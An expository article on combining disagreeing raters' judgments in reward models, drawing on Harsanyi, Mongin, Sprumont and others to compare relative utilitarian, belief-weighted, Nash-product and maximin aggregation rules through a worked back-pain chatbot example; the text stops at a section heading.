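# Combining feedback from raters who hold different beliefs: relative utilitarian and maximin rules for reward models

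## Background: raters who disagree about consequences as well as values

A reward model is a statistical model that scores the responses of an AI system such as a chatbot. Developers train it on the judgments of raters, who compare or grade responses, and then train the AI system to produce responses that score higher. Raters often disagree, sometimes about values (what result would be good for the person who asked) and sometimes about beliefs (what that person will do with the answer and what will happen as a result). Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one ranking, includes results on groups whose members differ in both values and beliefs.

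One family of rules in that literature puts each person's expected utility, the average value they expect from an option, on a scale from 0 to 1. Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of these numbers, with fixed weights. Relative maximin ranks them by the lowest number that anyone gets. Belief-weighted relative utilitarianism also uses a sum, but people's weights may change with the group members' beliefs. Rival approaches merge the group's beliefs and its values separately, or do not compare one person's utility with another's. All of these rules come from theorems about idealised people with definite preferences, and applying them to training AI systems takes further steps.

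### From pairwise labels to a single score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure, a rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers turn such labels into scores. They assume that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater's preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two qualities. The most common formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

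$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95% of the time.

Developers typically build the reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with a part that returns one number. They then adjust the parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means maximising the average of $\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Only score differences enter the formula, so the labels don't determine the zero point, and adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A later stage trains the language model to increase its expected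 score minus a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Developers include the penalty because strong optimisation of the score would exploit flaws in the reward model.

The formula uses the same $r$ for every rater. If two raters label the same pair differently, the fitted scores fall between their judgments, just as they would if one rater had given both labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) criticises the common practice of training towards the majority label and filtering out or down-weighting the items on which raters disagree most. It argues that the resulting score no longer carries any information about whether people disagreed.

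Careful, trained raters also disagree in this way. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists did not reach reliable agreement when judging whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes the divergence to different clinical philosophies. A clinical philosophy plausibly includes both a view of what patients tend to do with advice and a view of what counts as a good result for them, and the two are hard to separate. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) presents a method that models each rater's implicit safety rules and can locate the content on which raters disagree. It leaves the question of why they disagree to future work, and names distinct values, different assessments of risk and different lived experience as possible reasons.

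### States, beliefs and a running example

Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory precisely separates the two sources of disagreement. A *state* is one way the world might be, as far as the person knows. An *outcome* is what results. An *act* is an option that leads to an outcome in each state, and a *constant act* leads to the same outcome in every state. When a rater judges an AI's response, the response is the act. The rater's *belief* assigns a probability to each state.

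Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms, then the person ranks acts by expected utility:

$$V(f)=\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where $f(s)$ is the outcome of act $f$ in state $s$, $p$ is the person's belief and $u$ the person's utility function over outcomes. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, contrast this with the simpler theory of risk, whose standard case is roulette. There the probabilities come with the problem and everyone uses the same ones. Savage's case is closer to a horse race: nobody hands out probabilities, the theorem recovers them from the person's choices, and they usually differ from one person to the next.

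The preferences determine $p$ exactly, but they leave the zero and the unit of $u$ open, much as physics leaves open the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A 0–1 normalised utility settles both by convention. On a given list of outcomes, the worst for that person scores 0, the best scores 1, and the rest fall proportionally between:

$$\hat u(x)=\frac{u(x)-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}.$$

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some labels express no genuine preference, and that the signal in others ranges from weak to strong. The results below concern raters whose preferences are settled, so any problems they reveal are in addition to those caused by unsettled preferences.

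Suppose a user tells a health chatbot that an old back pain has flared up and asks what to do. Response F gives a five-day home routine of pacing, heat and gentle exercise. If the user follows it, they manage the flare alone (outcome *a*). If not, the pain continues until they see a clinician (outcome *b*). Response G arranges a phone call with a nurse (outcome *c*), and response H sends the user to a pharmacist for brief advice (outcome *d*). Neither G nor H involves a routine, so both count as constant acts in this example.

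Rater A values independence and thinks nine in ten readers will follow the routine, while Rater B values professional attention and thinks one in ten will.

| | Probability of "they follow" | *a*: alone | *b*: clinician | *c*: nurse call | *d*: pharmacist | Expected utility of F | of G | of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Rater B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

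F is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 to rater A and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to rater B. The figures are adapted from an example in Brandl's *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020).

Both raters mark F as better than G, rater A because A expects readers to cope alone, and rater B because B expects them to abandon the routine and end up in a clinic. They give the same label despite having opposite values on this point, a pattern that Philippe Mongin named spurious unanimity. Raters with the same values can also give opposite labels. A third rater with A's utilities and B's belief would value F at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 and would mark G as better.

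Suppose equal numbers of raters like A and raters like B label all three pairs without mistakes. Everyone prefers F to G, but the raters split evenly on F against H and on G against H. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put F about 0.76 above H, and H about 0.76 above G. Pooling labels this way works as a kind of vote, which F wins. Further training would then push the chatbot towards the home routine, and the data would not show that half of the routine's supporters expect it to fail.

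### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

One natural approach is to add up the raters' utilities rather than work with their labels. The classic argument for adding utilities comes from the theory of risk, where everyone accepts the same probabilities. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved what economists now call the social aggregation theorem. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* identifies it as one of three arguments for summing in that paper.

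The theorem concerns lotteries, options that give outcomes with agreed probabilities. It has two premises. First, each person, and also the collective ranking, follows expected utility theory. Second, the collective ranking obeys the Pareto principle: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the collective, and if some prefer the first while nobody prefers the second, the collective prefers the first. It follows that the collective utility of every lottery $\ell$ is a weighted sum of the individual utilities,

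$$W(\ell)=a_1U_1(\ell)+a_2U_2(\ell)+\dots+a_nU_n(\ell)+b,$$

with every $a_i$ positive. The premises make no mention of adding, and most economists accept both, so the sum in the conclusion comes as a surprise.

The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. First, utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying rater A's utility function by ten and dividing A's weight by ten leaves the collective ranking unchanged, so a weight of 2 for A means nothing until A's scale is fixed. Second, even with the scales fixed, every list of positive weights yields a ranking that satisfies both premises, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one list over another. This choice can change which response ranks first. Responses G and H, for example, are constant acts, so beliefs do not affect their utilities. Rater A gains 0.2 from H over G and rater B loses 0.15. The collective ranking puts H first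 if A's weight is more than three quarters of B's, and G first if it is less. The Pareto principle does not settle the ranking because the raters disagree. Mongin and Pivato report that Harsanyi recognized this problem in 1955 and accepted that different observers would arrive at different weights. They regret that in later work he chose utility functions that made the weights equal, a step that no premise of the theorem supports.

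### The impossibility for two raters with different beliefs

Harsanyi's sum depends on shared probabilities, and the same two premises conflict when people's beliefs differ. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved an early version of this result in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also required the rule for combining beliefs to respect unanimity and the whole procedure to be Pareto optimal. The only belief rules that meet these conditions are dictatorial, meaning that the group adopts one member's beliefs.

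Mongin showed in 1995, within Savage's framework, that the problem remains even without the requirement to handle beliefs and values separately. His theorem assumes only that the collective has some belief and some utility function, wherever they come from.

Let the collective have a belief $q$ and a utility function $v$. The Pareto principle again makes the collective's expected utility a weighted sum of the raters' expected utilities plus a constant, this time for acts instead of lotteries. Pick any outcome $z$ and shift all three utility functions so that $z$ has utility 0 for everyone. The shift alters no ranking, and it removes the constant. Now consider the act that gives outcome $x$ if an event $E$ occurs and $z$ if it does not. The $z$ part contributes nothing, so the weighted sum becomes

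$$v(x)\,q(E)=w_A\,u_A(x)\,p_A(E)+w_B\,u_B(x)\,p_B(E),$$

and this must hold for every outcome $x$ and every event $E$. On the left stands one product, a number for the outcome times a number for the event. On the right stands a sum of two such products, which in general does not reduce to one.

To find the exceptions, let $E$ be an event that is certain. All the probabilities are then 1, so $v(x)=w_Au_A(x)+w_Bu_B(x)$. Putting this back into the equation and collecting terms gives

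$$w_A\,u_A(x)\,[q(E)-p_A(E)]+w_B\,u_B(x)\,[q(E)-p_B(E)]=0.$$

If the raters share a belief, $q$ can equal it and both brackets vanish, which is Harsanyi's case. If they disagree about some event and both weights are nonzero, the brackets for that event cannot both be zero. If exactly one bracket is zero, the rater in the other term must have utility 0 for every outcome, and so is indifferent among them. If neither bracket is zero, $u_A$ is a fixed multiple of $u_B$ across all outcomes, so the raters have the same tastes up to scale, or exactly opposed tastes if the multiple is negative. Outside these cases, one weight must be zero, and the collective adopts the other rater's belief and values.

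The back-pain example illustrates the equation. Rater A gives *a* and *d* the same utility, so only B cares whether readers get *a* or *d*. B puts the chance that readers follow at 0.1, so for B the act "*d* if they follow, *a* if they do not" is exactly as good as a lottery with agreed odds of 10% for *d* and 90% for *a*. A is also indifferent between the act and the lottery, so by the Pareto principle the collective must be too. The collective must also rank *d* above *a*, because B prefers *d* and A is indifferent. Its probability that readers follow must therefore be 0.1.

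Now take a lottery L that gives *b* with probability 80% and *a* with probability 20%. B values L at 0.8, the same as *c*, while A values L at 0.2 and *c* at 0.8. Since only A cares about the choice between *c* and L, the same reasoning applied to acts built from *c* and L requires the collective's probability to be 0.9. This contradicts the probability derived earlier, so no single collective belief fits both cases.

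Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, explain intuitively what has gone wrong. If Amy expects sun and Bob expects rain, the Pareto principle favours plans that give Amy more when it is sunny and Bob more when it rains, so each person's effective weight depends on the weather. In the same way, with equal weights on A and B, A's utility counts nine times as much as B's if readers follow the routine, and a ninth as much if they do not. Savage's axioms rule this out for the collective because they require an outcome to have the same value in every state.

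The consequences of this disagreement depend on which form of the Pareto principle the collective must satisfy. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* considers two people whose beliefs differ and whose utilities are neither equivalent nor exactly opposed, as with raters A and B. If the collective must be indifferent whenever both people are, its ranking must be one person's own ranking or the exact reverse of it. If it must respect every unanimous strict preference, its ranking must be one person's own, which makes that person a dictator. If it must also side with one person whenever the other is indifferent, no ranking qualifies. For example, with A as dictator, the collective would be indifferent between *a* and *d* because A is, even though B prefers *d*.

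For larger groups, Mongin's general version of the theorem requires that no person's beliefs, or no person's utilities, can be written as a weighted combination of other people's. Several hundred raters judging a handful of outcomes cannot satisfy this condition, and Mongin and Pivato note that with more than two people there can be solutions in which both beliefs and utilities differ. These solutions would be of little use to a developer. The weights would have to make the many-person version of the equation hold for every outcome and every event, so the developer could not choose them on other grounds, such as treating raters equally.

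Mongin and Pivato review attempts to relax expected utility theory by dropping the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, which is Savage's central axiom, a choice between two acts should not depend on states where both give the same outcome. The impossibility remains even without it, as long as the theory keeps a much weaker condition called statewise dominance, under which an act that gives a better outcome in every state is the better act.

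Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, goes further and allows people to be unsure of their own probabilities. Each person has a utility function and also a function $c$ that assigns every possible belief $p$ a number of at least zero. The smaller the number, the more plausible the person finds that belief, and the most plausible ones get 0. The person ranks act $f$ at least as high as act $g$ only if

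$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))+c(p)\;\ge\;\sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s))\quad\text{for every belief } p.$$

So a less plausible belief can block the comparison only if it favours $g$ by a wide margin. Both the individuals and the collective leave some pairs of acts unranked. Nakamura also assumes that, for each person, some pair of outcomes matters only to that person, as *a* and *d* matter only to B.

Nakamura proves that with graded plausibility, at least one person gets a weight of zero unless some single belief is among the *most* plausible for everybody. An earlier theorem by Eric Danan and colleagues has a weaker condition. In their model each person has a set of admissible beliefs, and the collective can give everyone a positive weight as long as some belief belongs to every set. Suppose that rater A finds 0.9 most plausible, rater B finds 0.1 most plausible, and both regard 0.5 as quite possible. Under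 Nakamura's theorem at least one of them still gets a weight of zero, and the same would be true if the figures they found most plausible were 0.50 and 0.51.

### Ways out

A reward model arguably does not need a collective belief, and if so, the conflict matters little. The model's output is a score for each response. A developer who knew the expected utilities in the table could give F the score $0.9w_A+0.9w_B$, score G and H in the same way, and fully satisfy the Pareto principle. Under the theorems, those scores cannot be read as the expected utilities of one agent with a single forecast of what readers will do. Applying the theorems to training is an inference, since they concern preferences among acts, not reward models. If the inference is sound, the simplest way to avoid the conflict is to give up the single collective belief, calculate each rater's expected utility with that rater's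 own probabilities, and combine only the results. Relative utilitarianism and relative maximin both work this way.

The drawback is that the scores no longer contain a definite view of the facts. Mongin examined the general form of this approach, in which the collective's utility for an outcome can vary with the state. This removes the paradox, but many different beliefs then fit the same collective ranking equally well, and Mongin concluded that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". When he added a device that restores definite beliefs, the impossibility returned for any set of states on which people's utilities are diverse enough.

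Others keep the single belief and weaken the Pareto principle. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) requires the collective to respect unanimity only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. The collective's utility is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities, and its belief is a weighted average of the individual beliefs. This rule does not require the collective to prefer F to G, even though A and B both do, because they disagree about whether readers will follow the routine.

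A developer can also ignore utilities and use only the labels, which show which response each rater prefers but not how strongly. This requires no common scale and no view about anyone's probabilities, but it treats A's mild preference for H over F, a difference of 0.1, the same as B's preference for F over H, a difference of 0.25.

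## Adding up normalised utilities, with weights that depend on beliefs

The 0–1 scale keeps the strength of preference that pairwise labels leave out. Belief-weighted relative utilitarianism takes each rater's expected utility on that scale, $U_i^*(f)$, calculated with the rater's own belief $p_i$, and ranks responses by a weighted sum:

$$W(f)=\sum_i w_i(p_1,\dots,p_n)\,U_i^*(f).$$

The weight $w_i$ may depend on everybody's beliefs but not on anybody's utilities, so changing only the raters' tastes would leave all the weights the same.

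In the back-pain example, the utilities for outcomes *a* to *d* are already on this scale. Counting both raters equally gives F a score of 1.8, H 1.65 and G 1.6. If the weights instead add up to 1, with $w$ for rater A, F scores 0.9 and G 0.8 at any $w$, because both raters give them those scores. F therefore always beats G, as the Pareto principle requires. H scores $w+0.65(1-w)$, so it beats G only if $w$ exceeds 3/7 (about 0.43), where A's weight is three quarters of B's, and it beats F only if $w$ exceeds 5/7 (about 0.71).

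### Equal weights when everyone accepts the same probabilities

Harsanyi left open how to scale each person's utility, and the sum of 0–1 utilities first appeared in the theory of risk as an answer. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proposed to fix the scale by the best and worst options. Their objection to Harsanyi's theorem was that if nothing restricts the scale, it can depend in arbitrary ways on everyone else's preferences, and the sum becomes "basically meaningless" (quoted in Sprumont 2018, *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*).

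Dhillon and Mertens started from Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which makes the collective ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. They argue that anyone who wants to compare strengths of preference using only preferences must give this condition up. In the example, labels comparing G with H show only that A prefers H and B prefers G. We also need comparisons with other outcomes, such as *a* and *b*, to learn that A gains 0.2 from H while B loses only 0.15. Dhillon and Mertens weakened Arrow's axioms, applied them to lotteries and proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker set.

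A simpler route to the same rule comes from Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*. They imagine watching a planner who chooses for many different groups, and they ask at what rate the planner trades one person's chance of a best outcome against another's. Under relative utilitarianism the rate is always 1. Three conditions lead there:

- Separability makes the rate between two people depend only on those two people's preferences. This excludes a planner who gives extra weight to anyone whose tastes are unusual, perhaps to protect minorities.
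- Invariance concerns outcomes that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the other outcomes. A change in people's views of those outcomes alone must not affect the rate. This turns out to exclude a planner who gives less weight to people with "bad taste", and it makes every weight constant.
- Anonymity, which requires the planner to treat everyone symmetrically, makes the constants equal.

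The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many outcomes as people. With 200 raters, it would need over 1,200 outcomes, far more than most prompts have. Börgers and Choo also present their conditions as a possible description of how planners choose, and leave aside whether planners should choose that way.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, derive equal weights without comparing different groups. They measure the strength of a person's preference by the difference in 0–1 utility. Their impartiality axiom requires the collective to be indifferent between two options if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. For example, rater A prefers outcome *a* to *b* by a full point and rater B prefers *b* to *a* by a full point, so $w_A$ must equal $w_B$ in Harsanyi's weighted sum. For larger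 groups, the argument needs a pair of lotteries for each person that only that person cares about, which requires more outcomes than people. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that treating these utility differences as comparable between people is a normative judgment, and critics of the 0–1 scale dispute it.

They also compare their result with earlier work. Edi Karni worked with a single group in 1998, as Harsanyi had, and Uzi Segal derived the rule in 2000 from the problem of dividing a bundle of resources whose size can vary.

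These arguments require the collective to follow expected utility theory over lotteries with agreed probabilities. Mongin's theorem is an obstacle when beliefs differ, because the sum of 0–1 utilities then does not always give a ranking that satisfies Savage's axioms. Sprumont therefore thought it "completely unclear" how to adapt the arguments to uncertainty.

### Four conditions for raters whose beliefs differ

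Four conditions characterise belief-weighted relative utilitarianism in Savage's setting: the Pareto principle, continuity, independence of inessential expansions and the sure-thing principle. They apply to a procedure that takes any list of outcomes and any set of raters' preferences and returns a ranking of acts. Sprumont compares such a procedure to a constitution that the decision maker adopts before asking people what they want. A developer scoring responses to many thousands of prompts is in a similar position, since resetting the weights for each prompt would make arbitrary choices more likely.

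**The Pareto principle** implies that the collective ranking of acts depends only on each rater's expected utility. If two acts give every rater the same expected utility, every rater is indifferent between them, so the collective must be too. The strong form of the principle also ensures that no rater has zero weight.

Spurious unanimity is the obvious objection to this condition. If A and B favour F because of opposite forecasts, at least one of them is wrong. Sprumont replies that the probabilities in Savage's theory may not be pure forecasts. He cites Savage and Robert Aumann's discussion of a man whose wife is gravely ill. The man may think she will very likely die and still choose as if her death were improbable, because he wouldn't enjoy anything he received in a life without her. A "probability" of that kind cannot be mistaken, and it would be dangerous to overrule the man's preferences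 as if it were. Sprumont concedes that people also differ in their actual forecasts and that the Pareto principle is then problematic. His reply gives little support to F in the example, because the raters disagree about a factual question, namely how many readers will keep up a five-day routine.

**Continuity** prevents tiny changes in expected utility from reversing a clear collective preference. A rule that follows rater A and consults B only when A is indifferent satisfies the other three conditions. It ranks *d* above *a*, because A is indifferent between them and B prefers *d*. But if A's expected utility for *a* rose even slightly, the rule would rank *a* above *d*, however much B lost. Continuity excludes this rule and others that use one rater only to break another's ties.

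The 0–1 scale comes from **independence of inessential expansions**, which requires the ranking of existing acts to stay the same when a new outcome is added that changes nobody's best or worst outcome. If the clinic in the example introduces video consultations, which A rates at 0.7 and B at 0.5, the order of F, G and H must not change, but it may change if the clinic introduces something that B likes better than *b*.

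Combined with the Pareto principle, this condition removes almost everything else about the raters' tastes. The argument merges two problems into one, as Sprumont does in a related proof:

1. Take two prompts with separate lists of outcomes, judged by raters whose beliefs are the same for both. Suppose response $f$ to one prompt gives each rater the same normalised expected utility as response $f'$ to the other, and likewise for $g$ and $g'$.
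2. Put all the outcomes on one list and let each keep its 0–1 utility. Nothing on the merged list scores above 1 or below 0 for anyone, so the merger is an inessential expansion of both original lists.
3. Everyone is indifferent between $f$ and $f'$, and between $g$ and $g'$. By the Pareto principle, the collective is too.
4. The collective must therefore rank $f$ against $g$ exactly as it ranks $f'$ against $g'$.

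The ranking can now depend only on the raters' 0–1 expected utilities and their beliefs. Beliefs can still affect it because each rater has a single belief in the merged list, so the argument can't be used to link groups whose beliefs differ. The weights may therefore vary with beliefs but not with utilities.

The sure-thing principle then forces the rule to be additive. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, note that Savage introduced it informally to motivate two separate postulates. Under P2, the ranking of two acts doesn't depend on the states in which they agree, and under P3, the ranking of two outcomes is the same in every state. Of these, the theorem about belief-weighted sums uses only P2.

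To see how P2 produces a sum, take a coin toss that everyone considers fair and outcomes $x$, $y$ and $z$. Write $\mathbf u$ and $\mathbf v$ for the lists of all raters' utilities from $x$ and $y$. The acts "$x$ on heads, $z$ on tails" and "$y$ on heads, $z$ on tails" agree on tails, so their ranking cannot depend on what $z$ is. If the collective prefers the act with $x$ for one choice of $z$, it must also prefer it when $z$ is $x$ and when $z$ is $y$. Each rater's expected utility from a fair coin toss is the midpoint of two utilities, so

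$$\mathbf u\;\succ\;\tfrac12\mathbf u+\tfrac12\mathbf v\;\succ\;\mathbf v,$$

and the collective prefers $x$ to $y$ outright. It follows that adding the same amounts to two lists of utilities never changes their order. With continuity, only weighted sums have this property. For two raters, the pairs of utilities that the collective finds equally good lie on parallel straight lines, and the slope of the lines gives the ratio of the weights.

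Adding the square roots of the utilities, by contrast, would satisfy the other three conditions. Outcomes *a* and *b* would each score 1, but a fair coin toss between them would score about 1.41. The collective would therefore prefer "*a* on heads, *b* on tails" to *b*. P2 would then require it to prefer *a* to "*b* on heads, *a* on tails", but it would prefer that coin toss to *a*.

### From belief-dependent weights to equal ones

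The four conditions allow the weights to vary with beliefs and leave open how they should vary. Each row below is compatible with all four:

| Weight on A | F | G | H | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.685 | F, G, H |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.825 | F, H, G |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.965 | H, F, G |

The theorem allows a developer to choose the bottom row because A is optimistic about readers, or the top row because B is pessimistic. Whether a more accurate rater deserves more weight is a separate question, which the four conditions do not settle.

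Belief irrelevance requires the ranking of constant acts to stay the same when beliefs change but normalised utilities do not. G and H are constant acts, so their ranking may not depend on how many readers A or B expects to follow the routine. If a change in beliefs moved A's weight from 0.4 to 0.5, it would cross the 3/7 threshold and H would overtake G, although neither response involves the routine. Any two different sets of weights rank some pair of constant acts differently, so the weights cannot depend on beliefs. This gives relative utilitarianism with fixed weights, which can still favour one rater over another. Anonymity, the requirement that exchanging the raters' preferences leave the collective ranking unchanged, makes the weights equal.

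Without belief irrelevance, anonymity constrains the weights much less. Sprumont shows, for the product rule described below, that anonymity then makes the weights symmetric, so if two raters swap beliefs, they swap weights. The same reasoning applies to sums. A rule that weights A and B in proportion to the probability each gives to "they follow" satisfies anonymity and produces the bottom row of the table.

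Sprumont also considers state neutrality, which requires that the labels of the states make no difference. The proportional rule fails this condition, because swapping the labels "they follow" and "they do not" changes the weights. A and B have beliefs that mirror each other, so swapping the labels changes the list of beliefs in the same way as swapping the raters. State neutrality then requires their weights to stay the same, while anonymity requires them to change places, so the weights must be equal. Most groups lack this symmetry, and for them the two conditions do not settle the weights. For example, a rule that gives more weight to raters whose beliefs are close to the group's average satisfies both.

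### What the score means for a reward model

A developer with estimates of $W(f)$ could train a reward model to predict it and then train the chatbot to increase it, as with any other reward, though this step is an inference from the theorems.

Adding up utilities is also consistent with how training handles randomness. A chatbot samples its responses, and training raises the average score of the samples. If a chatbot gives F half the time and H half the time, its average score at equal weights is 1.725, halfway between 1.8 and 1.65. Adding up the raters' expected utilities for this random choice gives the same figure.

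Karni and Weymark define a 0–1 utility as a probability. For example, F has a utility of 0.9 for rater A because A finds it exactly as good as a 90% chance of A's best outcome and a 10% chance of A's worst. A developer who uses fixed weights needs to estimate only these overall judgments, but one who uses belief-dependent weights must also estimate what each rater expects to happen.

As Mongin's theorem implies, the score isn't based on any single forecast. Two more responses show this. Both recommend the home routine, but for readers who don't follow it, one recommends seeing the pharmacist (*d*) and the other arranges a nurse call (*c*). We assume the fallback doesn't change anyone's view of how many readers will follow the routine.

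| Response | Rater A | Rater B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist for everyone (H) | 1 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Nurse call for everyone (G) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Routine, with pharmacist as fallback | 1 | 0.585 | 1.585 |
| Routine, with nurse call as fallback | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.7 |

The pharmacist scores higher than the nurse when recommended to everyone, but lower when recommended as a fallback. B thinks the fallback will matter for nine readers in ten and A thinks it will matter for one in ten, so B's preference for the nurse outweighs A's preference when the service is a fallback. This reversal violates P3. An agent with one belief and one utility function would prefer the same service in both cases, provided it thought the fallback might be needed.

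Sprumont gives an example with two groups. In one, both members prefer $x$ to $y$ and share a belief. In the other, one member has that same taste and belief, while the second has the opposite taste and the opposite belief. With only two outcomes on the list, both groups produce the same collective ranking of acts. He concludes that a collective belief, if one exists, depends on the individual preferences behind the ranking and cannot be inferred from the ranking alone. For a developer, this suggests keeping a separate record of what raters expect, since it can't be recovered from the scores.

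In the welfare economics terms that Mongin and Pivato use, belief-weighted relative utilitarianism is an *ex ante* criterion, because it respects unanimous preferences that people hold before anyone knows the state. An *ex post* criterion respects unanimous preferences over outcomes and evaluates uncertain options by a principle of rational choice for society as a whole.

### Multiplying instead of adding

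To use the 0–1 scale, a developer must know each rater's best outcome, and Sprumont doubts that this is usually possible. He imagines two patients with different diseases. For each disease, research may produce no treatment (utility 0 for the patient concerned), a good one (½) or an excellent one (1). A good treatment for the first patient alone ties with a good treatment for the second alone, because each gives a sum of ½. Society then learns that an excellent treatment for the second disease is impossible. A good treatment is now the second patient's best outcome, so its normalised utility rises to 1, and helping the second patient gives the higher sum. Society therefore cannot compare two good treatments without knowing whether an excellent one is possible.

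Sprumont's alternative is to multiply. The belief-weighted Nash rule, which takes its name from John Nash's work on bargaining, ranks acts by

$$\prod_i U_i(f)^{\gamma_i(p_1,\dots,p_n)},$$

where each rater's worst outcome has utility 0 and the exponents are weights that add up to 1. As with the sum, the weights may depend on beliefs but not on utilities. The top of each scale is arbitrary, since doubling all of one rater's utilities multiplies every act's score by the same factor.

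The belief-weighted product satisfies independence of harmless expansions, but the sum does not. This condition says that adding an outcome must not change the ranking of existing acts if every rater finds it at least as good as their previous worst outcome. It is stronger than independence of inessential expansions, because the new outcome may be better than every existing one. Sprumont proves that belief-weighted products are the only rules that satisfy this condition along with continuity and a weak Pareto principle, which covers only unanimous strict preference and unanimous indifference. The key step is that if the top of a rater's scale can move freely, the ranking cannot depend on the scale's unit. The ranking must therefore stay the same when any one rater's utilities are multiplied by any positive number, which is true for products but not for sums.

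With equal weights, the two rules agree on the original back-pain example. Multiplying the raters' utilities gives F 0.81, H 0.65 and G 0.64. The rules disagree if the list of outcomes also includes a specialist's home visit, even though none of the three responses can arrange one. A finds the visit as good as a nurse call. For B, it is three times as far above *a* as *b* is, so B's other utilities shrink to a third of their former size. The sums become 1.2 for F, 1.22 for H and 1.07 for G, which puts H ahead of F. The products also shrink to a third, so their order stays the same.

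The product's ranking can still change when a new outcome is worse than anything on the list, and Sprumont gives an example in which adding one reverses part of the ranking. Requiring that no new outcome ever change the ranking would conflict with continuity and the weak Pareto principle, a result he regards as a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem.

Multiplying utilities violates the sure-thing principle (P2), just as summing their square roots did. Outcome *a* gives A everything and B nothing, and *b* does the reverse, so each has a product of 0. A fair coin toss between them gives both raters 0.5 and has a product of 0.25, so the collective strictly prefers the toss to either outcome. Sprumont defends this preference as fair. The collective prefers the toss to *b* because the toss gives both people a chance of what they want, and that reason does not support choosing *a* for certain,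 as P2 would demand. In his view, a condition that is compelling for one person's preferences may be unreasonable for a ranking that summarises several people's.

Ordinary training would not capture this advantage of the toss. A chatbot that led half its users to *a* and half to *b* would get a product of 0 on every response, and so an average of 0, even though each rater would value the random policy as a whole at 0.5. To reward that kind of fairness, a developer would have to score the distribution of responses rather than each response separately.

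## Protecting the worst-off rater: relative maximin and the rules between

A sum of utilities lets one rater's gain offset another's loss. At equal weights, the sum ranks H above G even though H leaves B less satisfied than the other rater. Relative maximin scores each option by the lowest 0–1 expected utility that any rater gets from it. F scores 0.9, G 0.8 and H 0.65, so this rule ranks G above H.

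Relative maximin still ranks F first. It does not protect against spurious unanimity, because it respects every unanimous strict preference, including A and B's preference for F over G, which rests on contradictory forecasts.

### A range of weights

A family of rules called relative fair rules connects the sum and the minimum. The developer chooses a set $M$ of weight lists instead of a single one. Each list $\mu$ gives every rater a weight of at least zero, and the weights in a list add up to 1. A response's score is its weighted sum under whichever list in $M$ is least favourable to it:

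$$W(f)=\min_{\mu\in M}\sum_i \mu_i\,U_i^*(f).$$

The set $M$ must be closed and convex, so it includes its boundary and every average of two lists in it. If $M$ contains a single list, the rule is relative utilitarianism. If $M$ contains all possible lists, the least favourable one puts all the weight on the least satisfied rater, and the rule is relative maximin.

Anonymity requires $M$ to be symmetric, which for two raters means a range centred on one half. If A's weight can lie anywhere between $\tfrac12-\delta$ and $\tfrac12+\delta$, the formula becomes

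$$W(f)=\frac{U_A^*(f)+U_B^*(f)}{2}-\delta\,\big|U_A^*(f)-U_B^*(f)\big|.$$

The score is the average minus a penalty for the gap between the raters. F and G have no gap, so only H's score changes with the range.

| Range of A's weight | F | G | H | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.825 | F, H, G |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8075 | F, H, G |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.79 | F, G, H |
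| 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | F, G, H |

H ranks below G once the range extends below 3/7, the weight at which the two responses tie under a fixed-weight sum. The theorems below do not determine how wide the range should be, so a developer has to decide how much average satisfaction to give up for a smaller gap.

### Why a coin toss can beat both outcomes

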